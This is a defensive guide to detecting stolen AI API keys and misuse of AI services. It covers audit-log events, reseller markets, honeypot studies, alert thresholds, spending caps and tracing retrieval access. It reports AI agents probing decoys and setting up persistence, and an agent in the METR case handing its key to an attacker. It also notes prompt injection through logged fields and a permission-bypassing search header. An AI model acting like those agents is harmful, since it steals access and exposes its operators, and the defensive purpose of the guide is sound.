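| First test | InvokeModel from a new address or client for that access key ID; ValidationException or AccessDenied; an output of one text token | A developer trying out new code |
| Survey of models | InvokeModel with many model IDs in quick succession; GetFoundationModelAvailability | A team comparing models |
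| Check of value and limits | GetCostAndUsage; ListServiceQuotas | A cost-management tool |
| Logging read or changed | GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, or the same name beginning with Put or Delete | A security inspection, or planned maintenance |
| New credentials | CreateUser, CreateAccessKey; CreateServiceSpecificCredential for a long-term Bedrock key | Routine replacement of keys |
| Higher limits | RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | A product that is growing |
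| Heavy use | A jump in InvokeModel, new Regions, costlier models, calls at unusual hours | A launch or a large batch job |

In OpenAI's audit log, the entries to look for at the middle steps are api_key.created, service_account.created and rate_limit.updated. On Google Cloud, they are the entries for creating service accounts, creating keys for those accounts and enabling a service.

Any one of these events is common in a busy account, but several within a few days from an address the company does not recognise are much harder to explain as normal use.

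### The resale market

The thief often isn't the person typing the prompts, which explains most of this behaviour. Resellers need a large stock of working keys, so they test many and keep checking them.

The trade was already visible in 2024. The script Sysdig found could check credentials for ten AI services, and OAI Reverse Proxy let an operator sell access to a pool of keys without showing customers the keys. Sysdig estimated that this abuse could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The figure was calculated, not taken from an actual bill. It assumed 500,000 text tokens a minute at an average of $0.016 per thousand, around the clock in each of four Regions, which comes to $46,080.

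Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security company Pillar Security observed a campaign that needed no stolen keys. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on decoys that imitated exposed AI systems. They call it the first LLMjacking campaign attributed to a named actor with a commercial marketplace. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked actors in a supply chain that found open endpoints, checked them and made money from them. Techzine also gives an average of 972 attacks a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days is an average of 875.

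In August 2026 Unit 42 described "transfer stations", middlemen who sell model access at a fraction of the official price, often on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy the seller's own credits anonymously. Many stations run on one of a few open-source programs, such as new-api and one-api, which rotate the real credentials, choose a model, bill the customer, rewrite prompts into a standard form and hide where requests came from. Unit 42 says that stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day. Many customers are developers who want cheap access. An operator can switch customers to a worse model without telling them, or search their sessions for secrets.

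Google's report of November 2026 calls such services "LLM Mixers" and finds that one group now breaks into companies while another resells the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from this gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Jet Night has also announced several outages to its customers, which Google thinks happened when victims revoked their keys.

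One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim's costs reached nearly $1 million. Press accounts don't make clear whether the whole bill came from those eight hours. If it did, each call cost a little under $2, which would mean very long prompts and answers, and a defender who counted only calls would underestimate the damage. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to pay such a bill itself. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as reporting charges above $100,000 in a single day in other cases, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

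The Wiz case shows what resold traffic looks like from the victim's side. The stolen key made about 800,000 Bedrock calls in 30 hours, until someone shut it off. The calls came first from the residential address and then, overnight, from an address at a hosting company. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's expensive Opus models. The key's permissions allowed an AWS option that spreads requests across Regions. The thief used it for every call, so AWS's rate limits slowed only about 6% of them and did not stop the thief.

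A reseller's customers also differ from each other more than a company's staff do, so stored prompts would probably cover unrelated subjects and languages. They would all seem to come from one caller because the reseller's server makes all the requests. Unit 42 saw malicious calls with the user agent "Go-http-client/2.0", the default for any program that uses Go's standard web library, so it is suspicious only where the company doesn't use Go.

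Names in a log can also be false. Markovic reports that one attacker registered a domain resembling one of the victim's internal machines and used it to channel the company's model access to a resale service called newapi.pro. Anyone skimming the log would have mistaken the traffic for the company's own. Checking the domain's network address against the company's list of machines would have exposed the deception.

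### What decoys have shown about speed

To measure how fast thieves use leaked credentials, Entro left its AWS keys as bait on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in Reddit forums for developers, and recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. Most visitors used scripts, though some seem to have explored by hand. The visitors then tried hundreds of times to run models, which Entro had blocked. Cabra doesn't give the number of keys or the experiment's date, so the average may be based on only a few leaks.

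hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a different kind of bait. The blogger and a colleague placed configuration files on their own decoy servers, with AWS credentials that raise an alarm whenever someone tries them. This records both the theft and the later use, so the two can be linked even when they come from different addresses. One visitor's software identified itself as "GrokBot", which was false. Client names in a log are whatever the caller chooses to send.

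Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. Moses reports on the AWS Security Blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot received requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing that criminals had adopted. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the agents were looking for keys in exposed installations of LiteLLM, a gateway, and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Gateways are an obvious target because, as Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out, one LiteLLM installation can hold keys for every provider it serves. The agents' requests included their working memory from criminal campaigns, so Amazon learned something about their activity elsewhere, which decoys rarely reveal. Application Security Standards found few details about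 the effect on victims.

In December 2026 Amazon published a faster example. The decoy imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, and offered a tool that appeared to return cloud credentials. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* that an AI agent chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It went on to carry out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including listing storage and user accounts and setting up scheduled jobs to keep its access.

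Agents this fast can still be careless. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 test runs of ARTEX in an AWS environment with planted decoys. The agent touched at least one decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and chose where to place these, so the rate at a real company would probably be lower.

These experiments show how quickly someone finds a credential left where thieves look. They can't show how long a key stays safe in a private repository or on an employee's laptop, or how many companies lose money, and they don't count intruders who recognise the bait. Pillar's 35,000 sessions are attempts against decoys, and one scanner can produce thousands of them. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* ("An AI agent tried to hack a fake AWS server"; Boero, 2026) reports that attempted attacks on AI systems recorded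 by MadPot rose by about 800% in six months. The same limits apply to that figure, and some of the rise could come from changes in the decoys.

Planted keys also have no normal use, so any request with one is suspicious, whereas a real victim has to find the thief's first call among thousands of legitimate ones. The 30 minutes in the Wiz cases is probably the better guide for a company whose supplier has lost its keys, though it rests on only two of those cases. Either way, a team that reviews its logs once a day will usually find the first test after it has happened. If the thief waits as long as this one did, the team can still catch the quiet checking before the heavy use begins.

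### Misuse that does not look like resale

Some intruders run their own models on the victim's machines instead of calling the provider's endpoint, so the invocation log stays empty. Google lists renting graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, among the ways thieves profit. On AWS, the trace is a RunInstances event with an unusually powerful machine type, often in a Region the company doesn't use, and the charges are for machine hours instead of text tokens. The thief in the Wiz case looked up the limits for virtual machines as well as for models, perhaps with this in mind. On a company's own servers, the signs are processors that are busy when nobody is working and unfamiliar programs.

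Misuse is harder to spot when an intruder combines several uses of stolen access. TechRadar describes an intruder who used stolen access to host public proxies that offered several companies' models under the invented brand D1337-KAIROS. The same intruder installed a hidden program that queried a model for its next commands and ran them locally. Requests like these can come from the victim's own machines, and a check for unfamiliar addresses would then miss them.

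Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Two of the platforms breached in October 2026, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed distillation attempts, and Read and McCarthy think demand for distillation helps drive key theft. Someone distilling a model can spread the requests over many accounts so that each looks moderately busy. Stored prompts might include long runs of similar questions that cover a subject systematically, with little of the back-and-forth of ordinary work. A single victim would still struggle to tell this from the activity of a reseller's busiest customer, but the provider is better placed because it can compare accounts.

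Quietly reading stored files leaves the least evidence, because it needs few requests and adds almost nothing to the bill. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports that attackers read production secrets (the passwords and keys of live systems) even though AWS had blocked some of their other calls. Blocked calls therefore do not show that an attack failed. After a run of them, the entry to look for is a call that succeeded, such as GetSecretValue, which returns a stored secret. Reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage produces a GetObject event, another of the data events that CloudTrail does not log by default.

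An intruder who uses stolen credentials to run models may also look for data. Antipov reports that the attackers in Google's cases also searched internal code repositories and looked for passwords in databases. They created hidden accounts and added SSH keys, which allow remote login to a server, so they could return later. A team that finds a huge model bill, revokes the key and closes the case may leave those accounts and SSH keys in place.

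## Setting alerts that catch misuse in time

An alert is a rule that searches the logs and notifies someone when it finds a match. Some rules look for events that should never happen, such as a request made with a decoy key, and work from the first day. Others compare current use with a baseline, the normal pattern for a key or an account, so the team needs a few weeks of records before it can set a sensible threshold.

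### Events that should never happen

A company that uses no generative AI can alert on every model call, and Red Canary expects this to produce few false alarms. Red Canary also advises blocking unused services with a deny policy at the highest level of the organisation, which overrules any permission granted lower down. The alert is still useful once the policy is in place, because a blocked call shows that somebody is trying out a credential.

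| Rule | Log field | Usual false alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a decoy key | The key's ID | An employee or a secret-scanning tool tries the key | An intruder who never finds the decoy, or recognises it |
| Any model call in an account that uses none | CloudTrail eventSource bedrock.amazonaws.com, with InvokeModel or Converse | An employee trying out a model | Calls to bedrock-mantle, which need separate logging and a different search |
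| Prompt logging deleted or redirected | CloudTrail eventName DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, or the same name beginning with Put | A planned move of the logs | A Region where the log was never on; a fault that stops the log |
| A long-lived key where the company issues only short-lived ones | CloudTrail userIdentity.type IAMUser with an accessKeyId beginning AKIA; on Azure, an empty objectId | An old program that nobody has converted | A stolen short-lived credential |
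| A model call with no matching retrieval from the key store | SecretGet in Azure Key Vault's log, compared with the time of the call | A program that keeps the key in memory | A thief's call made just as a real program fetches the key |

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) is a ready-made version of the logging rule, and Elastic rates it as high severity. The Put command can switch logging on, but it can also redirect the log to an intruder's storage, so whoever receives the alert has to check who owns the destination. Elastic's rule matches only successful commands. A second rule for failed commands would be worthwhile, because a program that only sends prompts does not need to change the logging settings.

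The key-store rule comes from Graeber. If every program fetches its Azure OpenAI key from Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for secrets, each successful model call should have a matching SecretGet event. Calls by a thief who already has the key will not. Graeber's sample query lists the calls with no retrieval within about two minutes, but it checks the two minutes after each call. Programs fetch the key before using it, so a team should change the query to check the two minutes before. The query reads only the gateway's log, so it will miss a thief who uses the key to call the model endpoint directly. On a busy service, some program fetches the key nearly every minute, so almost any stolen call will appear to have a match. The rule therefore suits a quiet service whose programs fetch the key each time they need it.

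Two more of Graeber's suggestions need no baseline. The first is to alert when an unexpected identity displays a resource's keys, which Azure's activity log records as an event ending in LISTKEYS/ACTION. Only a few known identities should do this, and the alert can fire before a thief has made any model calls. The second is to look for unexpected versions of the Azure OpenAI interface in the apiName field. Intruders have used the version dated 2022-12-01, which, unlike newer versions, lets a key holder list, create and delete model deployments.

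### Changes from normal use

A company that uses models every day also needs alerts for unusual amounts and unfamiliar patterns of use. These work best with a separate baseline for each key, because a thief could multiply a small key's use by fifty while hardly changing the company's total.

| Signal | Log field | Usual false alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | Cost by account, service and Region in the billing data | A launch or a large batch job | Late billing data; free credits; a theft that is small beside normal use |
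| Text tokens | Input and output counts in the invocation log or usage totals | A team that starts sending long documents | The usual number of text tokens sent to a costlier model |
| Error ratio | errorCode in CloudTrail; ResultSignature on Azure | A faulty software release or a provider outage | A thief whose calls mostly succeed, as in the Wiz case |
| New model | The model ID | A planned upgrade | A thief who uses the same models as the company |
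| New network | sourceIPAddress in CloudTrail; CallerIPAddress on Azure, with its last number masked | Travel, home working, a new server | Calls sent from the company's own machines |

Almost any spending alert threshold will work for a small user. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026, somebody ran up $82,314.44 on their key in two days, an average of about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a $50 alert would have fired within two minutes if it used current spending figures.

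The error ratio can help catch misuse when a thief's program is guessing at the right request format. wandering_weasel (2026), in *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, reports about 100,000 successful requests in a single-day burst, along with about 1.25 million that failed with a 400 error (a badly formed request). The developer's small app had made almost no Gemini requests in the previous 30 days. Billing data can omit failed requests, so the ratio should come from request logs. Microsoft, for example, charges for a failed request only if its service did some processing, so a request with a bad key, or one over the rate limit, costs nothing.

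The same developer also checked the app's web traffic, which had stayed flat because the thief was calling Gemini directly. Comparing model calls with application traffic is one of the better baseline rules because it helps distinguish misuse from a successful launch, which raises both. The rule fails when the thief sends requests through the app.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If a company has 2,000 keys and checks each one every hour, it runs 48,000 checks a day. If the alert rule wrongly fires in 0.1% of them, the team gets 48 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes one person a full eight-hour day. If thieves steal one key a month, the team has to review about 1,440 false alarms for every real theft.

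Requiring a second signal can sharply reduce false alarms, but it helps less when the two signals are related. Suppose the first signal is a jump in spend and the second is a new network, which appears in 1% of ordinary hours. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.48 checks a day, or about one false alarm every two days. In practice they are related, because a launch tends to raise spend and bring new servers into use at the same time. If a new network accompanies a quarter of the false spend alarms, the team still gets 12 false alarms a day.

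Requiring a second signal also means missing some thefts. If each signal appears independently in 90% of thefts, both appear in only 81%. A sensible compromise is to require two signals for a moderate rise but let an extreme rise, perhaps twenty times normal, trigger an alert by itself. The rules for forbidden events should also work alone, since the use of a decoy key needs no corroboration.

Checking every five minutes instead of every hour, with the same error rate, would raise the number of false alarms from 48 to 576. Many would be repeats, because one busy hour can set off twelve checks, so the alerting software should combine repeated alarms for the same key. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts who receive so many alarms that they struggle to pick out the real threats. Even a rule with a good detection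 rate may catch very little misuse if the person on duty has stopped reading its alerts.

### The cost of a late alert

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a theft of nearly $1 million in under eight hours, which is about $125,000 an hour, or $2,083 a minute. If the thief spent at a steady rate and the company's first check detected the theft, the loss before detection would depend on how often the company checked.

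| Time between checks | Largest loss before detection | Average loss before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | $10,400 | $5,200 |
| One hour | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| One day | $1 million | $833,000 |

The average loss with a daily check is so high because an eight-hour theft ends before the check two times out of three. Moving from daily to hourly checks saves far more money than moving from hourly to five-minute checks. After that, response time matters more than the interval between checks. Taking half an hour to read the alert and revoke the key adds $62,500 to the loss.

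Frequent checks are of little use if the data arrive late. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two designs for tracking each user's spending. One uses billing data, has a delay of about an hour and costs roughly $3.50 a month. The other reads the invocation log almost in real time and costs $15.50 a month. At the speed of the theft in Google's report, the faster design would save up to $125,000 for an extra $12 a month.

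On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended its Cost Anomaly Detection service to third-party models on Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude. The service uses machine learning to model normal spending, needs no setup for these models, and ranks the accounts, Regions and types of use that contributed most to a rise. Because it monitors costs, it is a useful backstop for a company that has written no rules of its own, but a poor substitute for an alert on request logs.

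Even five minutes can be too long. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which someone made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Only a limit that applies to each request as it arrives can interrupt a burst like that. For example, Anthropic's highest standard limit for a single model is 13,000 requests a minute, so most of those requests would have failed if sent to one of its models.

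### How METR missed a theft for three weeks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an account of how it failed to notice the theft of a key in March (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, but the machine held an API key for the account that METR used for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. An AI had written most of the code for the app that controlled the agents, and a fault in the app silently turned the login off, leaving the system open to anyone for several days.

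METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not have to pay this amount.

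METR gives three reasons for missing the misuse. Its staff were used to enormous volumes of text tokens and strange error messages, since large evaluations of unreleased models produce both. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests the provider had refused for exceeding rate limits. Finally, METR was not paying, so no budget ran out, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

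Once staff realised that the rise in use did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They cut off the researcher's access, saved a copy of the machine for investigation, replaced every credential on it and told the model's developer. METR and its security consultant found no sign that the attacker had got further than the one key. Since this theft and a separate attack in May, METR has added spend alerts to keys where it can, begun monitoring for unusual use of keys, and worked to remove uninformative alerts.

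An ordinary hourly alert might have missed the theft too. Over the three weeks (504 hours), the attacker used an average of about $1,190 an hour. METR doesn't publish its normal use, but suppose it was worth $1,000 an hour and an alert was set to fire at three times that. Average use including the theft would have been $2,190 an hour, well below the $3,000 threshold. The alert would have fired only in an hour when the attacker or METR's own staff used much more than usual.

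A seven-day running total would have worked better. Normal use for a week would be $168,000, so a limit of 1.5 times normal would be $252,000, and the total would have passed it after $84,000 of stolen use. At $1,190 an hour, the theft would have taken about 71 hours to reach that amount. METR would have known within three days and lost $84,000 instead of $600,000.

The improvement comes from the tighter limit. At three times normal, or $504,000, the weekly alert would not have fired either, because the total with the theft levels off at about $368,000. A team can use a tighter limit over a week because busy and quiet hours partly cancel out. If each hour varied independently with a standard deviation of $1,000, the weekly total would have a standard deviation of only about $13,000, and $252,000 would be more than six standard deviations above normal. METR's evaluations probably last for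 days at a time, which would make its weekly totals vary much more than that. Subtracting the use expected from planned evaluations would remove some of the variation.

The baseline also has to come from a period before the theft. If the software compares each week with the one before, the second week of a steady theft looks normal. A team can avoid this by changing the baseline only after somebody has explained the increase.

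Other signals might have caught the misuse sooner. An alert for requests from new networks would have fired if the attacker used the key from another network, but not if they sent the requests from the researcher's machine. If METR had listed the networks where its keys were supposed to be used, the same alert might have flagged the researcher's personal machine before the attacker found it.

### Spending limits that stop requests

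An alert sends a message and lets requests continue, whereas a hard spending limit makes them fail. Providers have used similar words for both, and have sometimes changed one into the other. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed project limits now only sent notifications, although the documentation still described them as limits. Baker (2026) reports in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that OpenAI brought hard limits back to its API on 22 July.

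| Service | Hard spending limit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Monthly, for the organisation or a project | The customer has to turn on enforcement; a little extra use can get through |
| Anthropic API | Monthly, for the organisation or a workspace | Customers on the Custom tier have no cap by default |
| Google's Gemini API and Agent Platform | Monthly, for one service in one project | A short delay, with the customer paying for any excess |
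| Mistral | Monthly, for a workspace | Other workspaces need their own limits |
| Amazon Bedrock | None ready-made; the customer can build one | It acts only when billing data arrive |
| Azure OpenAI | None; budgets only send alerts or start the customer's own automation | A gateway can limit text tokens for each key |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests over the limit fail with an error code that shows whether the organisation's or the project's limit was reached. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, which apply even if the customer sets no limit. The highest cap would stop a theft running at $125,000 an hour within 96 minutes. A limit on Anthropic's default workspace can miss some use, including sessions of its managed agents, so a customer should also set one for the whole organisation. Mistral's *Manage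 Workspace usage and limits* describes a cap for each workspace.

Google Cloud calculates its cap from estimated list prices before credits, so the cap should also count use covered by free credits, which would have suited METR. However, once somebody lifts the cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. An employee who lifts it to restore a product, without realising that a thief caused the stoppage, removes the protection while the theft continues.

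The delay before a spending cap takes effect can also matter. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts it at about ten minutes for caps set in AI Studio, its website for developers. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a customer with a €600 limit reports reaching €1,006.55 at the end of May, with a spike of €409.29. If the total and the spike are for the same month, the customer had used about €597 before the spike, and nearly all of the spike exceeded the limit. At $2,083 a minute, a ten-minute delay would cost nearly $21,000.

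On Amazon Bedrock, the customer has to assemble a hard spending limit from several parts. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes a setup in which a small program runs when a team's spending reaches 100% of its budget. The program attaches a deny policy to the team's role, which blocks that role's model calls. The budget counts only costs that carry the team's tag, and the tag belongs to an inference profile, a named route to a model. A thief who calls the model without using the profile would probably create untagged costs, which the budget would not count. The policy also blocks only one role. A second budget for the whole account would cover the untagged costs, but the company would have to decide whom to block when spending reaches that limit.

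Azure OpenAI had no hard limit as of April 2026, but Microsoft offers a gateway rule that caps each key's text tokens per minute or over a longer period. Anthropic's gateway can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month, according to *Claude apps gateway spend limits*. Daily caps are much better against theft, because a monthly cap must allow for a month of normal use, and a thief who gets in on the 1st can use nearly all of it. Neither gateway can stop a thief who has the provider's own key and goes straight to the provider.

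Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow. Its "ramp limit" is the customer's highest recent use of a model per minute plus a fixed step, and requests above it fail with the code ramp_limit_exceeded. The limit slows a thief down, and the code is a good trigger for an alert because it means use has risen unusually fast. Requests sent in batches for later processing are exempt.

Hard limits carry a risk, because a thief who uses up the limit also stops the company's product. Separate projects, each with its own limit, reduce the damage. A test project can have a low limit because interrupting it does little harm, while an important product may need a high limit with alerts set well below it.

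### What research on log analysis adds

Researchers have tried to replace fixed thresholds with systems that learn what normal logs look like, or with language models that read the logs. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared several of these on SSH logins to one Linux machine in a laboratory. They condensed hundreds of log events into 75 short descriptions of behaviour, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address, and labelled 24 of them normal and 51 suspicious.

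| System | Suspicious cases detected | False alarms among normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 45 of 51 (88.2%) | 2 of 24 (8.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, another small language model | 35 of 51 (68.6%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| Wazuh, which applies fixed rules | 16 of 51 (31.4%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| OpenSearch, which learns statistical patterns | 13 of 51 (25.5%) | 0 of 24 |

Llama's advantage was largest in the 20 borderline suspicious cases. It detected 80% of them, compared with 20% for Wazuh and 15% for OpenSearch. A third language model, GPT-OSS 20B, answered in the required format in only 22 of the 75 cases. All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

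The comparison favours the language models, though. They read descriptions in which a person had already picked out the related events, and their instructions listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour. In a real log, finding the twenty related entries among millions is most of the work. Twenty-four normal cases are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate. With two errors in 24, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%, and even with OpenSearch's perfect score, it could be above 10%.

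A false alarm rate of 8.3% would be too high for the company with 2,000 keys, because 48,000 checks a day would produce 4,000 false alarms. The model could still be useful for reviewing alarms from the threshold rule. If it made the same proportion of mistakes on that rule's 48 daily false alarms, it would leave four for a person to examine. The true number would probably be higher, because those 48 cases already look odd. The model would also wrongly dismiss about one real theft in eight, so it should sort the alarms by urgency rather than delete any.

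A model that reviews logs is vulnerable to prompt injection, because an intruder can put instructions in a logged client name or prompt. The model should therefore not be able to close alarms or change rules.

None of this research used logs from model endpoints. Henshaw and Karmakar used SSH logins, and most of the earlier studies they review used public collections of logs from supercomputers and large file systems. To find out whether a language model would help, a company should test one on its own past alarms, including any that turned out to be real.

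### Rehearsing an alert safely

A team can start testing its alert rules without sending any requests. It copies a month of usage records, adds an invented theft, such as $1,190 an hour on one key, and runs the rules on the copy to see when each would have fired. Running the rules on the original records shows how many false alarms to expect. The team can then repeat the test with a theft lasting a few hours and with a low, steady one lasting weeks.

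That tests the rule but not the path from the log to a person's phone. To test the whole path, Red Canary suggests temporarily lowering a threshold until normal activity triggers an alert. It warns against doing this with a control that blocks requests, which could interrupt real work. It also suggests a small program that imitates an attack and runs again whenever somebody changes the rule.

To imitate model misuse, the team can send a few short requests from a test account, using a long-lived key created for the test and restricted to one cheap model. The team should use harmless prompts, set a small spending limit and agree when the key will expire. One person outside the team on duty should know about the test in advance, so that nobody calls the directors or reports a theft to the provider. A request with a decoy key can test the simplest alert rule.

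A hard limit needs a separate test. AWS re:Post recommends setting a limit of about $1 on a test profile, using it a little, and checking that further calls fail with AccessDeniedException. The tester then runs the program that restores access and puts the real limit back. A new cost tag appears in Amazon's budgets only after a resource with that tag has incurred charges, so a team that skips the test may not notice that its budget isn't tracking any spending.

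During each rehearsal, the team should note when it sent the request, when the log entry arrived, when the alert fired and when somebody read it. An alert from a rule that runs every five minutes can still take 40 minutes to reach a person if the log arrives late and the alert goes to a shared mailbox. At the rate of the theft in Google's report, that delay would cost about $83,000. Afterwards, the team should delete the test key, restore any threshold it lowered and run the rule once more to confirm that it still works.

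## Recognising access to connected data

Someone who steals documents through a company assistant is unlikely to trigger a spending alert, and the log entries look normal. The database log records the application's service account running a permitted query, and the model endpoint's log records a successful request, but neither records whether the user was authorised to see the answer.

An assistant can expose confidential data even when the application has no fault. Cisco's incident response team describes an employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, who asks an assistant questions meant to bring up confidential documents. The assistant summarises the documents because the model doesn't account for access controls. Cisco doesn't consider this a breach in the traditional sense, since the system worked as designed.

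### One shared account or each user's own identity

An application that uses a shared account logs in to the data source as itself, so it has to work out which results each user may see. If it instead passes on proof of the user's identity, the data source applies that user's permissions.

| | Shared account | Passed-through identity |
|---|---|---|
| What a user can reach | Everything the account can read, unless the application filters the results | What that user may read |
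| What a stolen employee login can reach | The same as above | That employee's documents |
| What a stolen application credential can reach | Everything the account can read | Little, if the source also demands a user's access token |
| Name in the data source's log | The service account | The user, if the source records it |

The "if" in the last cell matters because a data source can check a user's identity without recording it. Azure AI Search filters results by the user's access token, but according to Microsoft's *Configure diagnostic logging for Azure AI Search*, it doesn't log the identity of the person or application reading the content. A company could therefore enforce every permission correctly and still have no record of who read what. Microsoft tells customers who need that record to build it into their own application.

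AWS's *Using trusted identity propagation with customer managed applications* explains how a company's own application can request data on behalf of a signed-in user, with access based on that user's permissions. According to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, CloudTrail then records the user's ID in the OnBehalfOf field. A sample entry in AWS's *Including IAM Identity Center user context in CloudTrail logs* contains this ID and the role that read the storage, so an investigator can see who asked for the data and which program fetched it. AWS also used to offer a setting that logged the user's identity without using it to decide access, so investigators could identify a user who read too much, but the setting did not prevent it.

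Passing the identity through does not always apply the latest permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a design that copies each document's permissions into the search index when it copies the text. An employee who loses access to a SharePoint folder might therefore keep receiving passages from it until the index is updated.

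Azure AI Search also has a preview troubleshooting feature that ignores document permissions. According to Microsoft, a caller with the right role can add the header x-ms-enable-elevated-read to a search and receive results from every document. Microsoft does not list headers among the search log's fields, so a company should probably set an alert for any new grant of that role and have its own application record each use of the header.

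### Following one request through the logs

A shared request number can connect a user to the data the application fetched. The first company program to receive the question creates the number and passes it to every later step. It should not accept a number from the user's browser, because an intruder could reuse somebody else's.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how much holiday their team has left, and the web application gives the question the number 7f3a.

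1. The web application records 7f3a with the employee's name, the time and the network address.
2. The agent searches the document index for the holiday policy. It records 7f3a-1 with the search text and the ID of each document that came back.
3. The agent calls a tool that reads the staff database. The tool records 7f3a-2 with its name and the values it received. It also puts 7f3a-2 in a comment inside the database query, so that the number appears in the database's own log if that log keeps the text of queries.
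4. The agent sends the question and the results to the model through the gateway, which records 7f3a-3 together with the provider's own request ID.

An investigator can use any of these entries to find the others. The suffixes are useful because an agent often searches or calls tools several times before it answers one question.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that applications record details of each retrieval, including each document's ID or web address, its rank in the results, its source, and a hash of the passage (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes). The paper proposes the hash mainly for detecting tampering, but the hash can also help an investigator prove later which version of a passage somebody received, without keeping a second copy of the text. It is a position paper, and much of what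 it recommends recording is meant to detect prompt injection and other attacks on the model.

Some services don't accept a request number from outside. Microsoft's list of fields for the Azure AI Search log includes the operation, the index, the search text and the number of documents processed, but no request number. An investigator would have to match entries by time and search text, which is unreliable when many people ask similar questions. On Bedrock, each call has its own requestID. According to AWS, the extra CloudTrail entry for a streamed answer repeats that ID in its parentRequestId field, so the two entries are easy to join.

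If every query from the assistant carries a number, a query without one probably came from somebody using the assistant's database credential outside the assistant. Scheduled jobs, such as the nightly update of the search index, should use a separate account so that they don't set off alerts for missing numbers. This check fails if the intruder controls the application, because the application will then number the intruder's queries too.

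### A user with 200 documents who received 1,240

In a hypothetical company, an assistant searches one index through a shared account. The developers forgot to copy the documents' permissions into the index, so every search covers every document. One employee is permitted to read 200 of the documents. One evening, somebody using that employee's login asks 310 questions in about two and a half hours. Each search returns eight passages, for a total of 2,480 passages from 1,240 different documents. Other staff make 3,000 searches that day.

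| Record | What it contains | What it would reveal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | One normal sign-in | Nothing unusual |
| Web application | 310 numbered questions from this employee | A busy evening, but not which documents were involved |
| Model endpoint | 310 successful requests with the gateway's key | Neither the user nor the documents |
| Search index | 3,310 searches, with their text and the number of documents processed | About 10% more searches than the other staff made, with no user and no document names |
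| Original document store | The nightly read by the indexing program | Nothing, because the passages came from the index's copy |
| Agent's retrieval record | Request numbers and document IDs | 1,240 documents over the evening, but not who received them |
| Permission list | The employee's 200 documents | Nothing about what anyone read |

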